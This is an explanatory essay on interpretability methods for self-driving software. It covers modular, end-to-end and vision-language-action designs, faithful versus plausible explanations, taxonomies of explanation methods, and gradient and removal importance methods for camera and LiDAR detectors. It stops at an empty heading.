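# Interpreting perception, planning and control models for self-driving: surrogate, importance and inherent methods

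## Driving software and the question of why it acted

The software in a self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes in response to its cameras and other sensors. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers (parameters) that a training procedure has adjusted over many hours of driving, and only in small part from rules that an engineer wrote. When such a car brakes, the network outputs a path or a brake command but no reason for it. Research on interpretability, or explainable AI, develops methods for recovering that reason. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 publications in this field and sorts the methods by driving task, by how the driving model represents information, and by the stage, mode and scope of the explanation.

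More road testing would not remove the need to ask why the software acted. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* that nobody can list every situation a car may meet. A good score on recorded drives also does not guarantee good driving, because on the road each action the car takes changes its surroundings.

Suppose a self-driving car is following a van towards a junction. The traffic light turns red, the van's brake lights come on, and the car brakes to a stop behind the van. Either the red light or the slowing van would have been a good reason to brake, so someone watching from the pavement can't tell whether the software responded to the light, the van or both.

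### From camera image to brake pressure

The older way to build driving software is the modular pipeline, a chain of separate programs that each do one part of the job. Stanley, which in 2005 became the first driverless car to finish the desert race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a modular pipeline, as did Boss, which won DARPA's urban contest two years later. Engineers divide the pipeline in various ways, and Kuznietsov and colleagues divide it into three parts.

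Perception turns camera images, laser scans and other sensor data into something like a list of what is in the scene. In one scene, the list might include a van 15 metres ahead in the same lane and slowing down, a red traffic light that governs the lane, the lane markings, and the car's own position on the map. Prediction uses the list to estimate where the van will be over the next few seconds. Planning uses it to choose a route to the destination, a manoeuvre for the moment and a trajectory. The red light does not alter the route, and the manoeuvre is to stop behind the van. The trajectory gives the car's position at each instant, and it must avoid a collision and be gentle enough for the passengers. Control uses the trajectory and the car's measured speed and heading to output a steering angle, a throttle value and a brake value, which it keeps correcting as the car strays from the trajectory.

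Because the parts pass each other data that people can read, an engineer can inspect that data to locate a fault. If the car had run the red light, the engineer would check the list that perception produced. If the red light was missing from the list, the fault lay in perception, and otherwise it lay in a later stage. But the list doesn't show which pixels led perception to report a red light. And if the planner is also a learned network, a list containing both a red light and a slowing van doesn't show which one made the car stop. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes other problems with this design, including how perception errors grow as they pass through later stages and how hand-made interfaces break down in unusual situations.

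An end-to-end model replaces perception, prediction and planning, and sometimes control too, with one trained network. Pomerleau built the first vision-based neural driving model in 1988. An end-to-end model takes in camera images, often with laser scans and the car's own speed. It may output a row of points (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), … that the car should reach at fixed future times; two curves, one for speed and one for how sharply the path bends; or the steering, throttle and brake commands themselves. In the scene with the van, it might output points that get closer together and end a few metres short of the van.

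A common way to train such a network is imitation, also called behaviour cloning. The network receives a recorded moment, its output is compared with what the human driver did next, and its parameters are adjusted to narrow the gap. The recording does not contain the driver's reason. In city traffic, red lights and braking vans tend to occur together, so a network can match the driver closely by responding to either one. Responding to the one that was not the driver's reason is called causal confusion, which Hu and colleagues list among the weaknesses that make imitation-trained models unreliable in rare situations. Some end-to-end models, such as UniAD and VAD, learn perception tasks along with planning, so an engineer can inspect detected objects or a map alongside the planned path. These outputs do not establish whether the path depended on those objects in a given case.

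A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is an end-to-end model built on a language model that also accepts images. Hu and colleagues write its general form as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of the camera images, the car's own state and a text instruction. The vision-language network F turns x into an internal representation, which H turns into an action a. Because F can produce text, a VLA can output reasons in words as well as a path.

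Alpamayo, a family of open VLAs from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a current example, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how it works. Its vision-language network takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes a short reasoning text, such as "slow down because the light is red", one piece at a time. A separate network, the action expert, then starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory, using values that the vision-language network computed and stored. The largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 32 billion parameters and also outputs named manoeuvres such as "yield" and "stop" (NVIDIA, 2026). It is a teacher model, from which developers can derive smaller models that run inside the vehicle. In other VLAs, the language model has less direct influence on the driving. It supplies a manoeuvre or a rationale, and a separate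 planner computes the path.

Companies mix these designs. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, but the same article disputes the common view that Waymo, the robotaxi company, has stuck with hand-written rules. Waymo's research model EMMA maps camera data directly to paths, objects and road layout. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which the components exchange learned vectors and train as one system, but also produce explicit objects and road elements. Waymo (2026) objects that the decisions of pure end-to-end systems are hard to understand, and in Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its head of onboard software says that competitors' reliance on such systems introduces risks.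 Waymo has a commercial interest in criticizing its competitors, but the decisions of these systems are indeed hard to understand. The trucking company Einride will at first run Alpamayo, a VLA, only in "shadow mode", according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*. The model will run alongside the existing software without controlling the truck, and engineers will compare its decisions with those of the software and the human driver.

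### What the parameters leave out

An engineer who has a neural network's parameters can calculate its output for any input. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies its input numbers by parameters, adds up the products and passes the sums through a fixed function to the next layer. For the braking scene, the engineer could print every multiplication between the pixels and the brake value. The printout would be a complete and correct account of why the brake value was high, but nobody could use it. Zablocki and colleagues write that an explanation of a neural network has to be both complete and comprehensible, and that these two goals conflict.

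A driving model is hard to explain partly because its input is pixels, which record colour and brightness but do not mark off "red light" as a unit. Its parameters have no labels either. Training adjusts them jointly to reduce the total error, so the effect of each depends on the others, and the response to a red light may involve many parameters that also affect the response to brake lights, shop signs and sunsets. An expert can therefore know how many layers the model has and how they connect, yet be unable to explain the values that training produced.

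By contrast, each term has its own meaning in a written rule such as "if the light for this lane is red and the car can stop before the line, stop." Kuznietsov and colleagues call such a representation symbolic and that of a neural network sub-symbolic. They also note in their review that a system made entirely of readable parts can be too large for anyone to follow.

### Interpretable and explainable systems

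For Kuznietsov and colleagues a system is interpretable if it is simple enough that a reasonably experienced user can understand both the output and the causal process that led to it from the input. A planner made of twenty written rules qualifies. To find out why it braked, the engineer looks up which rule fired. A system is explainable if its output comes with a second output that has the form of an explanation. A network that brakes, together with a program that prints "stopping for the red light", meets this definition, and the printed sentence may be wrong about what happened inside the network. (Usage varies. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about software that processes language, use the two words interchangeably.)

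Justifiability is distinct from both properties, though easily confused with either. A decision is justifiable if one can say why it was a good decision, even if one cannot say how the system reached it. Stopping behind a van at a red light is justifiable however the network reached that decision. A passenger who is told "the light was red" learns a fact about the road but may learn nothing about how the software works.

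### Faithful and plausible accounts

Suppose a developer runs a method that scores how much each pixel influenced the braking. It produces a heat map, a copy of the camera image with the high-scoring regions in bright colours, and the brightest patch lies on the van. The map looks right because a human driver would have been watching the van too, but the network may have reacted to the light. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process.

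Three imaginary networks make the difference concrete. Each would brake in the original scene, and they part company only when someone edits it.

| What the network responds to | Original scene | Van removed, light still red | Light turned green, van still slowing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The light only | brakes | brakes | does not brake |
| The van only | brakes | does not brake | brakes |
| Either one | brakes | brakes | brakes |

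A heat map highlighting the van would look equally plausible for all of these networks, but it would be wrong for the one that responds only to the light. That network would run into a van that stops at a green light, while the network that responds only to the van would drive through a red light whenever it was first in the queue. The edits can also mislead. Removing one cause at a time changes nothing for the network that responds to either, so a hasty tester could conclude that neither mattered.

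Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that needs testing. In a test they call erasure, the tester deletes the parts of the input that the map marks as most important and checks whether the output changes. They rule out asking people whether the explanation seems right, because anyone who could judge that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The difference between how right an explanation seems and how accurately it describes the model is greatest for programs that learn to write explanations from human-written examples. Such a program learns what a person would say about a car stopping at a junction, but nothing in its training requires the explanation to match what made the driving network brake.

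Zablocki and colleagues hold that explanations from transparent systems are faithful by design, and that only explanations produced afterward by a separate procedure may persuade instead of report. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, argue that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim to verify. Their example is attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input, which researchers took for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on it. Zablocki and colleagues are surely right about the planner with twenty rules, because the rule that fired is the process. For a VLA, Jacovi and Goldberg's caution is warranted. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes Alpamayo's trajectory as correctly reflecting the written reasoning. But *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* describes the action expert as drawing on the stored values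 for the images and the car's recent motion as well as those for the text, so nothing in that design forces the trajectory to follow from the written reasoning.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because the results can vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so will differ from what the model did for some inputs. They want faithfulness measured by degree, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for a particular model or kind of input.

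### Who wants to know

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends partly on who is asking for it. In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) distinguish users and bystanders from developers and technicians, and both from regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. They also distinguish between asking why the vehicle did something, why it did not do something else, and what it would do if things were different.

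A passenger in the braking car wants a short answer to "why have we stopped?". User studies that Zablocki and colleagues cite found that explanations increase trust more when they come before the manoeuvre than after it, and that too much information can make passengers anxious. A developer asks "what if" questions, such as whether the car would have stopped without the van. If it wouldn't have, the network needs more training on empty junctions. A safety assessor cares little about this one stop and wants to know whether the car stops for red lights in all the conditions for which its maker declares it safe, including low sun and heavy rain.

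Accident investigators work backwards from the outcome, often without a witness. Omeiza and colleagues illustrate this with the "Molly problem", a case described by the International Telecommunication Union in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl named Molly as she crosses a road alone, and no one sees it happen. The main clues to the cause would then be what the car detected and which road rules and signs it acted on. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when a judge relies on a model's account of its own prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An investigator faces the same risk if a convincing heat map highlights an object that did not influence the car's decision.

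## The axes of classification: task, representation, stage, mode and scope

An investigator who receives a heat map of the stop behind the van needs to classify it before asking whether it is faithful. The map may concern the detector or the planner. The network may have produced it while driving, or an engineer may have computed it afterwards from the recording. It may apply only to this stop or to red lights in general. A taxonomy of explanation methods treats each of these distinctions as an axis and gives every method a value on it.

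Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers that propose or use such taxonomies. Some classify methods by functioning, or how a method gets information out of a model, for example by altering the input and watching the output. Others classify them by result, or what a method produces, such as a list of important features. A third group uses several separate dimensions, and the rest mix all of these on one level, which makes overlapping categories look exclusive. Speith's own proposal adds functioning and result to the separate dimensions of stage, applicability (whether a method works on any model or only on a particular kind), scope and output format.

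Kuznietsov and colleagues adapt this list. They keep stage and scope, their "mode" corresponds to Speith's result, and their "medium" corresponds to the output format. They add an axis for representation and drop applicability and functioning. They say there are six categories but describe only five. The driving task, which they use to organize the rows of their tables, could be counted as the sixth.

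### Task and representation

The task axis records whether the explained model handles perception, planning and prediction, control, or several of these in an end-to-end model. A heat map explaining the detector's output for the red light belongs under perception, even if the investigator mainly wants to understand the braking. An explanation of why the planner stopped the car belongs under planning and prediction.

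The representation axis records how the driving model represents the information it uses to make decisions. A model can be symbolic, like the planner with twenty written rules, sub-symbolic, or mixed, with parts of both kinds. One model that Kuznietsov and colleagues list as mixed is a lane-change predictor by Wang and colleagues, which combines a recurrent neural network with hand-made features and explicit rules. The axis describes the driving model, not the explanation, so a neural planner is still classified as sub-symbolic when an engineer fits a readable decision tree to it.

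### Stage

Stage describes whether an explanation comes from the decision process itself (ante-hoc) or from a separate procedure run after the decision (post-hoc). If the twenty-rule planner logs the rule that fired, the log is an ante-hoc explanation. An engineer who hides one patch after another of the recorded image and notes how the brake value changes produces a post-hoc explanation.

Kuznietsov and colleagues usually assume that a post-hoc method has access only to the decision system and its inputs and outputs, so it can work with any representation. They confine ante-hoc explanation to symbolic and mixed models, reasoning that a black box contains nothing that can be read directly. They also regard ante-hoc explanations as generally more trustworthy and easier to verify, so assigning a method to the wrong stage can mislead someone about how far to rely on it.

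### Mode

Mode is the form of the explanation. For the stop behind the van, an importance explanation would be a set of scores, say 0.6 for the van and 0.3 for the light. A surrogate would be a smaller, readable model that imitates the planner, such as a decision tree with the branch "if the light is red, brake". An example-based explanation would be another scene, either a recorded stop that the model treats as typical or a counterfactual, such as the same junction with a green light, where the model drives on. In the inherent mode, the driving model is itself readable, so it serves as the explanation without a separate object.

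Kuznietsov and colleagues have a reservation about each of these methods. It is hard to quantify how faithfully a surrogate represents the original model. An example helps only users who interpret it correctly. Importance scores don't establish causation, since one can often change them without changing the prediction. They also doubt that inherently readable models would make the system more trustworthy to most of the people concerned, because reading one takes so much effort.

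### Scope and medium

Scope is the range of cases an explanation is meant to cover. The scores for the van and the light are local because they concern one stop. A cohort explanation covers a group of cases, such as all stops in low sun. An engineer works at this level when using ScrutinAI, Haedecke and colleagues' toolbox, to group pedestrians by which body parts are visible and find the groups that a detector handles badly. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour in every scene.

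A method can be both global and local in scope. Speith points out that a decision tree may be too large to understand as a whole, while a single path through it remains easy to trace. Kuznietsov and colleagues accordingly list two methods that use decision trees to predict other drivers' goals under both scopes.

The medium is the form in which an explanation is presented, usually a picture or a sentence. Kuznietsov and colleagues call it crucial to whether people understand the explanation, but they could not list a medium for most of the methods in their table of interpretable designs. They criticize researchers for often presenting a score plot or tree diagram "as is", without considering who will read it.

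### Four methods on the axes

The following values are the ones that the definitions, or the closest entries in the tables of Kuznietsov and colleagues, would assign.

| Method | Task | Representation | Stage | Mode | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heat map on an object detector | perception | sub-symbolic | post-hoc | importance | local |
| Decision tree fitted to a neural planner | planning and prediction | sub-symbolic | post-hoc | surrogate | global |
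| Tree-search planner | planning and prediction | symbolic | ante-hoc | inherent | global |
| End-to-end network with attention | end-to-end | sub-symbolic | ante-hoc (disputable) | importance | local |

The two trees in the table relate to their planners differently. An engineer builds the decision tree to imitate an existing planner, and it may misrepresent how that planner behaves. The tree-search planner simulates short sequences of manoeuvres, such as "follow, then stop" or "change lane, then continue", and chooses between them by comparing their outcomes. Its tree is the record of that comparison, so there is no separate model for it to misrepresent.

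A network with attention is difficult to classify. Its attention weights are ante-hoc in the sense that the network produces them while computing the steering or braking, without a separate procedure. But the rest of the network is as hard to interpret as it would be without attention.

### Sorting by use

Kuznietsov and colleagues organize their survey by a different principle, namely what the readable part is for. They distinguish five uses.

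In interpretable design, the readable model does the driving task itself, as the tree-search planner does. With an interpretable surrogate, a black box does the task and a readable model imitates it so that people can understand the black box. In interpretable monitoring, a readable model checks the black box's output while the car is driving. For example, Hacker and colleagues' monitor for traffic-sign recognition computes a heat map for each sign by hiding parts of the image, then measures the map's distance from a stored map for that category of sign. A large distance suggests that the network relied on unusual parts of the image to recognize the sign.

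Auxiliary explanations are extra information that the decision algorithm produces as it runs, such as attention weights, a sentence or an overhead map of the scene. They take little extra work to obtain, but Kuznietsov and colleagues judge that they usually reveal too little about the decision to improve safety. Interpretable safety validation takes place before deployment and uses a readable algorithm to control the other road users in a test, with the aim of provoking a failure. Corso and Kochenderfer write this test behaviour in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. A reader can follow why a simulated van braked when it did, but this explains the test scenario more than the car's software. Li and colleagues' work is also in this group but doesn't match the definition. As the review describes it, the work highlights image regions to explain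 why a system classified a vehicle as dangerous, and it involves no adversarial traffic.

The same technique can have several uses. Decision trees predict the goals of other drivers (design), imitate a route planner (surrogate) and check planned lane changes (monitoring). Schmidt and colleagues trained the lane-change tree to imitate a neural policy that had been trained for safe driving, so the tree's use is monitoring but its mode is surrogate.

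"Surrogate" names both a use and a mode, and the two coincide less often than one would expect. Of the ten papers in the table of surrogate models, six have the mode "importance". Of the eight papers with the mode "surrogate" across all four tables, half are listed under design or monitoring. The six may still be classified correctly. Ponn and colleagues, for example, trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from facts about the surroundings how well a camera-based detector would perform. They then computed how much each fact contributed to the forest's predictions, so the engineer receives a list of importance scores even though the forest is a surrogate.

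Speith handles such cases by allowing more than one value. For example, Speith counts LIME as both a surrogate and an importance method. LIME fits a small readable model to the black box's behaviour around one input and takes importance scores from that model. If Kuznietsov and colleagues had allowed multiple values, Ponn's forest would have had both modes, and anyone looking for surrogates on the mode axis would have found it.

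### Testing the definitions against the tables

The rule that ante-hoc explanation requires a symbolic or mixed model fails most often. In the table of auxiliary explanations by Kuznietsov and colleagues, every end-to-end model is necessarily sub-symbolic, yet 13 of the 18 papers on such models use ante-hoc explanation. Most of the 13 use attention or generate sentences. The table of interpretable designs adds cases from perception, such as Losch and colleagues' network for labelling image pixels, in which each channel of an intermediate layer represents a visual concept that people can name.

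The case for relaxing the rule is fair for Losch's network. Its later layers have to work from the named concepts, so a person can inspect what those layers received, even though everything in the network is a learned number. The case is much weaker for the attention models, given the doubts about attention as an explanation. Kuznietsov and colleagues share those doubts, yet they file many attention models under the stage they describe as generally more trustworthy, so a developer who relied on the label alone would trust attention too much.

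The trouble seems to be that "ante-hoc" covers two different properties. The first is that the explanation arises while the decision is being computed, and the second is that the decision depends on what a person reads as the explanation, in a way the person can follow. A rule that fired has both properties. An attention weight has the first, but experiments must determine how much of the second it has. Where the tables list a method as "ante-hoc", it is safest to assume only the first property.

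Kuznietsov and colleagues classify three other papers as both post-hoc and inherent. By the definitions this should be impossible, since an inherent explanation is the model itself and leaves no work for a later procedure. The three are Gou and colleagues' tool for examining traffic-light detectors; Kronenberger and colleagues' traffic-sign network, which also outputs colours, shapes and symbols as a check on its own answer; and Sadat and colleagues' end-to-end planner, which forecasts the areas other road users will occupy. "Ante-hoc" would suit Sadat's planner better, because the cost function that scores candidate paths takes the forecast map as an input, so the map helps to determine the path. Kuznietsov and colleagues do classify as ante-hoc a driving network by Chen and colleagues that also outputs an overhead map of the scene.

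Three papers that use Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions of an image activated a network, are classified in three different ways. Kolekar and colleagues applied it to a network that labels pixels, and their paper is classified as post-hoc, with the mode "importance" and an auxiliary use. Karim and colleagues used it for an accident predictor, which is classified as monitoring. Yoneda and colleagues trained a network to recognize sun glare and used Grad-CAM to locate the glare in the image. Their paper is classified as ante-hoc and inherent, and it appears in the table of interpretable designs, perhaps because the heat map is the system's useful output rather than an explanation of it. But computing a heat map from a neural network doesn't make the network readable, and an interpretable design must, by definition, reveal how its inputs cause its output.

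The remaining problems concern mode and scope. Kuznietsov and colleagues argue that a surrogate is global because it represents the entire decision process. But the table lists Mishra and colleagues' decision tree for a route-planning agent as local, and a clustering of a neural controller's response signals as a cohort explanation. These entries look right to me only if scope refers to what the reader is shown rather than what the surrogate was fitted on, and the definition leaves this unclear.

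 The reader of Mishra's tree, for example, follows one decision at a time, although the tree as a whole imitates the agent.

The taxonomy includes the mode "example", but no paper in any of the tables has it. The work of Zemni and colleagues could have been listed there. They built a generator that makes slightly changed versions of a driving scene, object by object, and compared what an end-to-end model did with each. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe the results as counterfactual explanations in their text but enter the mode as "importance" in their table. That entry is defensible because the comparison shows which objects mattered, but a reader who searched the mode column for counterfactuals would wrongly conclude that nobody had made any.

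### Which axes vary freely

Four tasks, three representations, two stages, four modes and three scopes give 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 288 combinations, but only 68 are possible if the relations Kuznietsov and colleagues describe between the axes are treated as strict. They write that ante-hoc explanations are inherent and need a symbolic or mixed model, that surrogates are global, and that importance scores and examples are local or cohort in scope. Under these rules, a sub-symbolic model allows five post-hoc combinations of stage, mode and scope, and a symbolic or mixed model allows the same five plus three ante-hoc ones. The three modular tasks therefore have 3 × (5 + 8 + 8) = 63 combinations, and end-to-end models, which are always sub-symbolic, add 5.

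Stage and mode are the most closely related axes. An inherent explanation should be ante-hoc by definition, and a surrogate should be post-hoc because it needs a finished model to imitate. Importance methods can belong to either stage, since the scores can come from attention inside the network or from an engineer hiding patches of the input after training. Mode and scope are less closely related. Importance scores are mostly local, but a symbolic model that predicts what pedestrians will do combines the importance mode with a global scope.

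Task and medium come closest to being independent of the rest. The same importance scores can appear in a heat map or a sentence, and the definition of a surrogate does not restrict it to planners. Speith calls the dimensions of such taxonomies "mostly independent", which is truer of their definitions than of the methods researchers have built. In practice, someone who knows a method's task and mode can guess where it falls on most of the other axes, though the stage needs checking when the mode is importance.

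### Other ways to divide the field

Zablocki and colleagues first separate methods that explain a finished driving model from models that are more interpretable by design. They split the post-hoc methods by scope, and the designs by whether the readable part is at the input or in an intermediate representation. They don't need a representation axis because they cover only neural networks that learn to drive from camera images by imitation. They put counterfactuals under a separate heading. They argue that a heat map answers a "where" question about the image, while a counterfactual answers a "what" question by showing what would have to change for the model to decide differently. By this distinction, Zemni's generator should be classified separately from heat maps.

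Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish explanations by format: rules, numbers, text, pictures or a combination. *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* divides methods first by format, then by the models they apply to. This scheme can separate similar methods. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features, and integrated gradients, which scores inputs by following the network's gradients, both produce importance scores, but in Speith's comparison, Vilone and Longo class SHAP as numerical and integrated gradients as visual. The format matters a good deal to a passenger, but it doesn't affect whether the scores are faithful.

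*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) merges the terms of more than 50 earlier surveys. It separates the thing to be explained from the component that explains it, and it includes portability, which is whether a method needs access to the model's internals. Portability is close to the applicability axis that Kuznietsov and colleagues dropped. Without it, two methods that Yang and colleagues proposed for making heat maps for an end-to-end controller share one row in the table, with the same value on every axis. One method reads the network's internal layers, and the other covers parts of the image and compares the controller's outputs. An outside assessor who can send images to the controller but cannot see its internal layers could use only the second method.

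The schemes classify a system by Kim and colleagues in very different ways. A driving network with attention predicts the vehicle's controls. Kim's team then trained a second network to write sentences such as "because the yellow bus has stopped" while attending to the same parts of the image as the driving network.

- Kuznietsov and colleagues file the system as ante-hoc, with the mode "importance" and the medium "textual".
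- Zablocki and colleagues list it among the designs, but remark that it is akin to a post-hoc system because the second network comes after the first.
- By the formats of Vilone and Longo, the sentences would be textual, whichever network wrote them and whenever it learned to.
- By the definitions of Schwalbe and Finzel, the driving network would not be an interpretable model, since it needs an additional component to explain it.

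Schwalbe and Finzel's definitions seem the most useful here because they distinguish the network that drives from the model that writes the explanation. The aligned attention ties the explanation only loosely to the driving network, and nothing makes the controls depend on the words.

In other cases, Zablocki and colleagues treat a model as interpretable by design whereas Kuznietsov and colleagues list it as post-hoc. Examples are Sadat's planner and a steering network by Cultrera and colleagues that weights regions of the image by attention. A lower bar for "ante-hoc" in Kuznietsov and colleagues' classification therefore does not explain all the differences between the two.

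Concept-based methods fit none of these schemes well. TCAV, for instance, measures how much a user-defined concept matters to a network's classification. Speith found it under "concept models" in one taxonomy and under "meta-explanation", the combining of other explanations, in another. Speith would group it with the importance methods and add a level for the kind of feature being scored. For a driving model, that level would separate scores for pixels, objects such as the van, and concepts such as "car ahead".

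## Importance methods for perception: which pixels and points mattered

An engineer who wants to know which pixels led a detector to report a red light can score each pixel in two ways. A gradient method uses the network's parameters to calculate how the output would respond to slight changes in the input or in an intermediate layer. A removal method needs only inputs and outputs. The engineer hides parts of the image, runs the detector again and measures how much the output changes.

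### Following the gradient

The simplest gradient method takes the score S that the network gives to "red light" and calculates ∂S/∂x for each pixel value x, which is how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. A pixel can matter and still have a gradient near zero. If the network is already certain of the red light, making the lamp a little brighter changes nothing. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline input x̄, such as a black image, moving towards the real image in small steps and adding up the gradients on the way. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it as

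IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Another variant, guided backpropagation, sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, which gives crisp pictures.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording where and how strongly it responded. Grad-CAM starts from one output number y, such as the score for "red light". For each feature map Aₖ, it averages the gradient of y over the map's N cells to get a weight:

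αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative values with zero:

M = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The engineer enlarges M to the size of the image and lays it over the picture as a heat map.

Suppose there are only two feature maps. A₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] responds at the top left, where the lamp is, and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 2]] responds at the bottom right, where there is a shop sign. If the weights are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is [[0.5, 0], [0, −0.5]]. The last step sets negative values to zero, which gives [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]]. The sign counted against "red light" as strongly as the lamp counted for it, but the heat map leaves the sign blank, as if it had no effect. Someone investigating why a detector missed a light would therefore learn more from the weighted sum than from the heat map.

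### Hiding parts of the image

The oldest removal method is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus slid a covering patch across the image and recorded the drop in the score at each position. Like removing one cause at a time from the braking scene, this fails when the evidence is redundant. For instance, if a junction has two red lamps and either is enough for the network, covering one hardly lowers the score.

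RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, hides many parts of the image at once. It generates random masks, runs the network on each masked image and gives each pixel the average score from the runs in which it was visible. Some masks hide both lamps, so redundant evidence shows up in the averages.

Suppose the image has two regions, the lamp and the van, and the score for "red light" is 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only the lamp, 0.2 with only the van and 0.1 with neither. The lamp's importance is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85 and the van's is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. A region without any influence would get 0.5, the average over all four masks, so only the excess over 0.5 is informative. That excess is 0.35 for the lamp and 0.05 for the van, so the van contributed one seventh as much as the lamp.

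RISE still scores each pixel separately, which can hide evidence that pixels provide only in combination. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) therefore selects patches by their joint contribution, either inserting them into the image or deleting them from it.

### Boxes and per-pixel labels

A classifier outputs one score per class, but an object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. Masking part of the image can shift, shrink or remove a box, or make new ones appear. D-RISE, the version of RISE for detectors, compares the original box with every box in the new output and uses the similarity of the best match in place of the class score. If masking shifts the box halfway off the object, the score falls but not to zero.

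For a gradient method, the engineer has to choose one number to differentiate, and the map shows which parts of the input affect that number. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) made separate maps for a detection's class and for the coordinates of its box, because the pixels that determine a box's left edge may differ from those that identify the object. For a network that labels every pixel, the engineer can use the sum of the "road" scores over a chosen patch of the image, as Seg-Grad-CAM does.

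*XD-RCDepth* (2025) has a similar problem because its network combines radar and camera data to estimate a depth for every pixel. It takes the mean predicted depth as y and computes Grad-CAM maps for a large "teacher" and a small "student" network. The maps are used for training, so they don't need to convince a person. Part of the student's training penalty is one minus the cosine similarity of the two maps, so the student learns to rely on the same regions as the teacher.

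### Removing laser points

A LiDAR sensor measures distance with laser pulses and returns a 3D point cloud. Gradients often can't reach the points because some detectors first sort them into a grid, a step that has no derivative. *OccAM's Laser* (Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates each point's importance by removing points.

Schinagl and colleagues divide space into cubes with 20 cm edges and keep or drop all the points in a cube together, because dropping points one at a time would take too many runs and would almost never hide a whole car door. They rotate and shift the grid at random in every run, so neighbouring points can still get different scores. They also adjust the probability of keeping a cube for distance, setting it to 0.15 at 25 metres, because a car 10 metres away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 metres away. Without the adjustment, the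 detector would almost always find the near car and almost never the far one, and neither result would be informative.

After each run, the method compares the original box with the new ones. A pair scores zero if the classes differ or the boxes do not overlap. Otherwise the score is the product of the new box's confidence and three measures of agreement, for position, size and heading. A box with a confidence of 0.8, a centre 0.2 metres off, a size agreement of 0.9 and a heading 0.1 radians off would score 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52. A point's importance is the best score from each run, averaged over the runs that included the point. With 3,000 runs, one scan takes about 50 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which is acceptable in a laboratory but far too slow for a moving car.

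Schinagl and colleagues applied this mainly to PointPillars, a detector that groups points into vertical columns, using the public driving dataset KITTI. Licence plates, roof rails and the pillars between the windows scored highest for cars, and the outline of the head and shoulders scored highest for pedestrians. When they trained PointPillars without data on the strength of the laser reflections, importance moved from the plates towards the car's edges, which supports their view that plates matter because they reflect so well.

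They also removed the points inside each detected box, starting with the most important. Detections got worse faster than with random removal, and more slowly than with random removal when the least important points went first. This check is useful but lenient, because they also compute the importance scores by deleting points.

Other methods for LiDAR detectors use the network's internals. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) factorizes the detector's internal feature values into a few recurring patterns, combines these into one map of the scene, and uses the gradient for a single detected object to narrow the map to that object. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) produces a map for a whole class of objects. It computes integrated gradients for each car, resamples the scores onto a common 64 × 32 grid seen from above, and sums the grids over scenes from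 KITTI and nuScenes, another driving dataset. For PointPillars, the evidence was mostly near the left corner of the car, while for the detector SECOND it formed an L along the edges of the box.

You and colleagues conclude that these detectors rely on a small part of each object. In their test on KITTI cars, PointPillars missed every car after they deleted 30 narrow slices of points in the order given by the map, compared with 50 in random order. The map's details call for more caution. A cell's value is the sum of its points' scores, so a cell can rank high partly because many laser pulses hit that part of the car, and a view from above cannot separate a licence plate from the bumper below it. Schinagl and colleagues average the scores within each cell and keep the height, which makes their class maps easier to interpret.

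### Which sensor mattered

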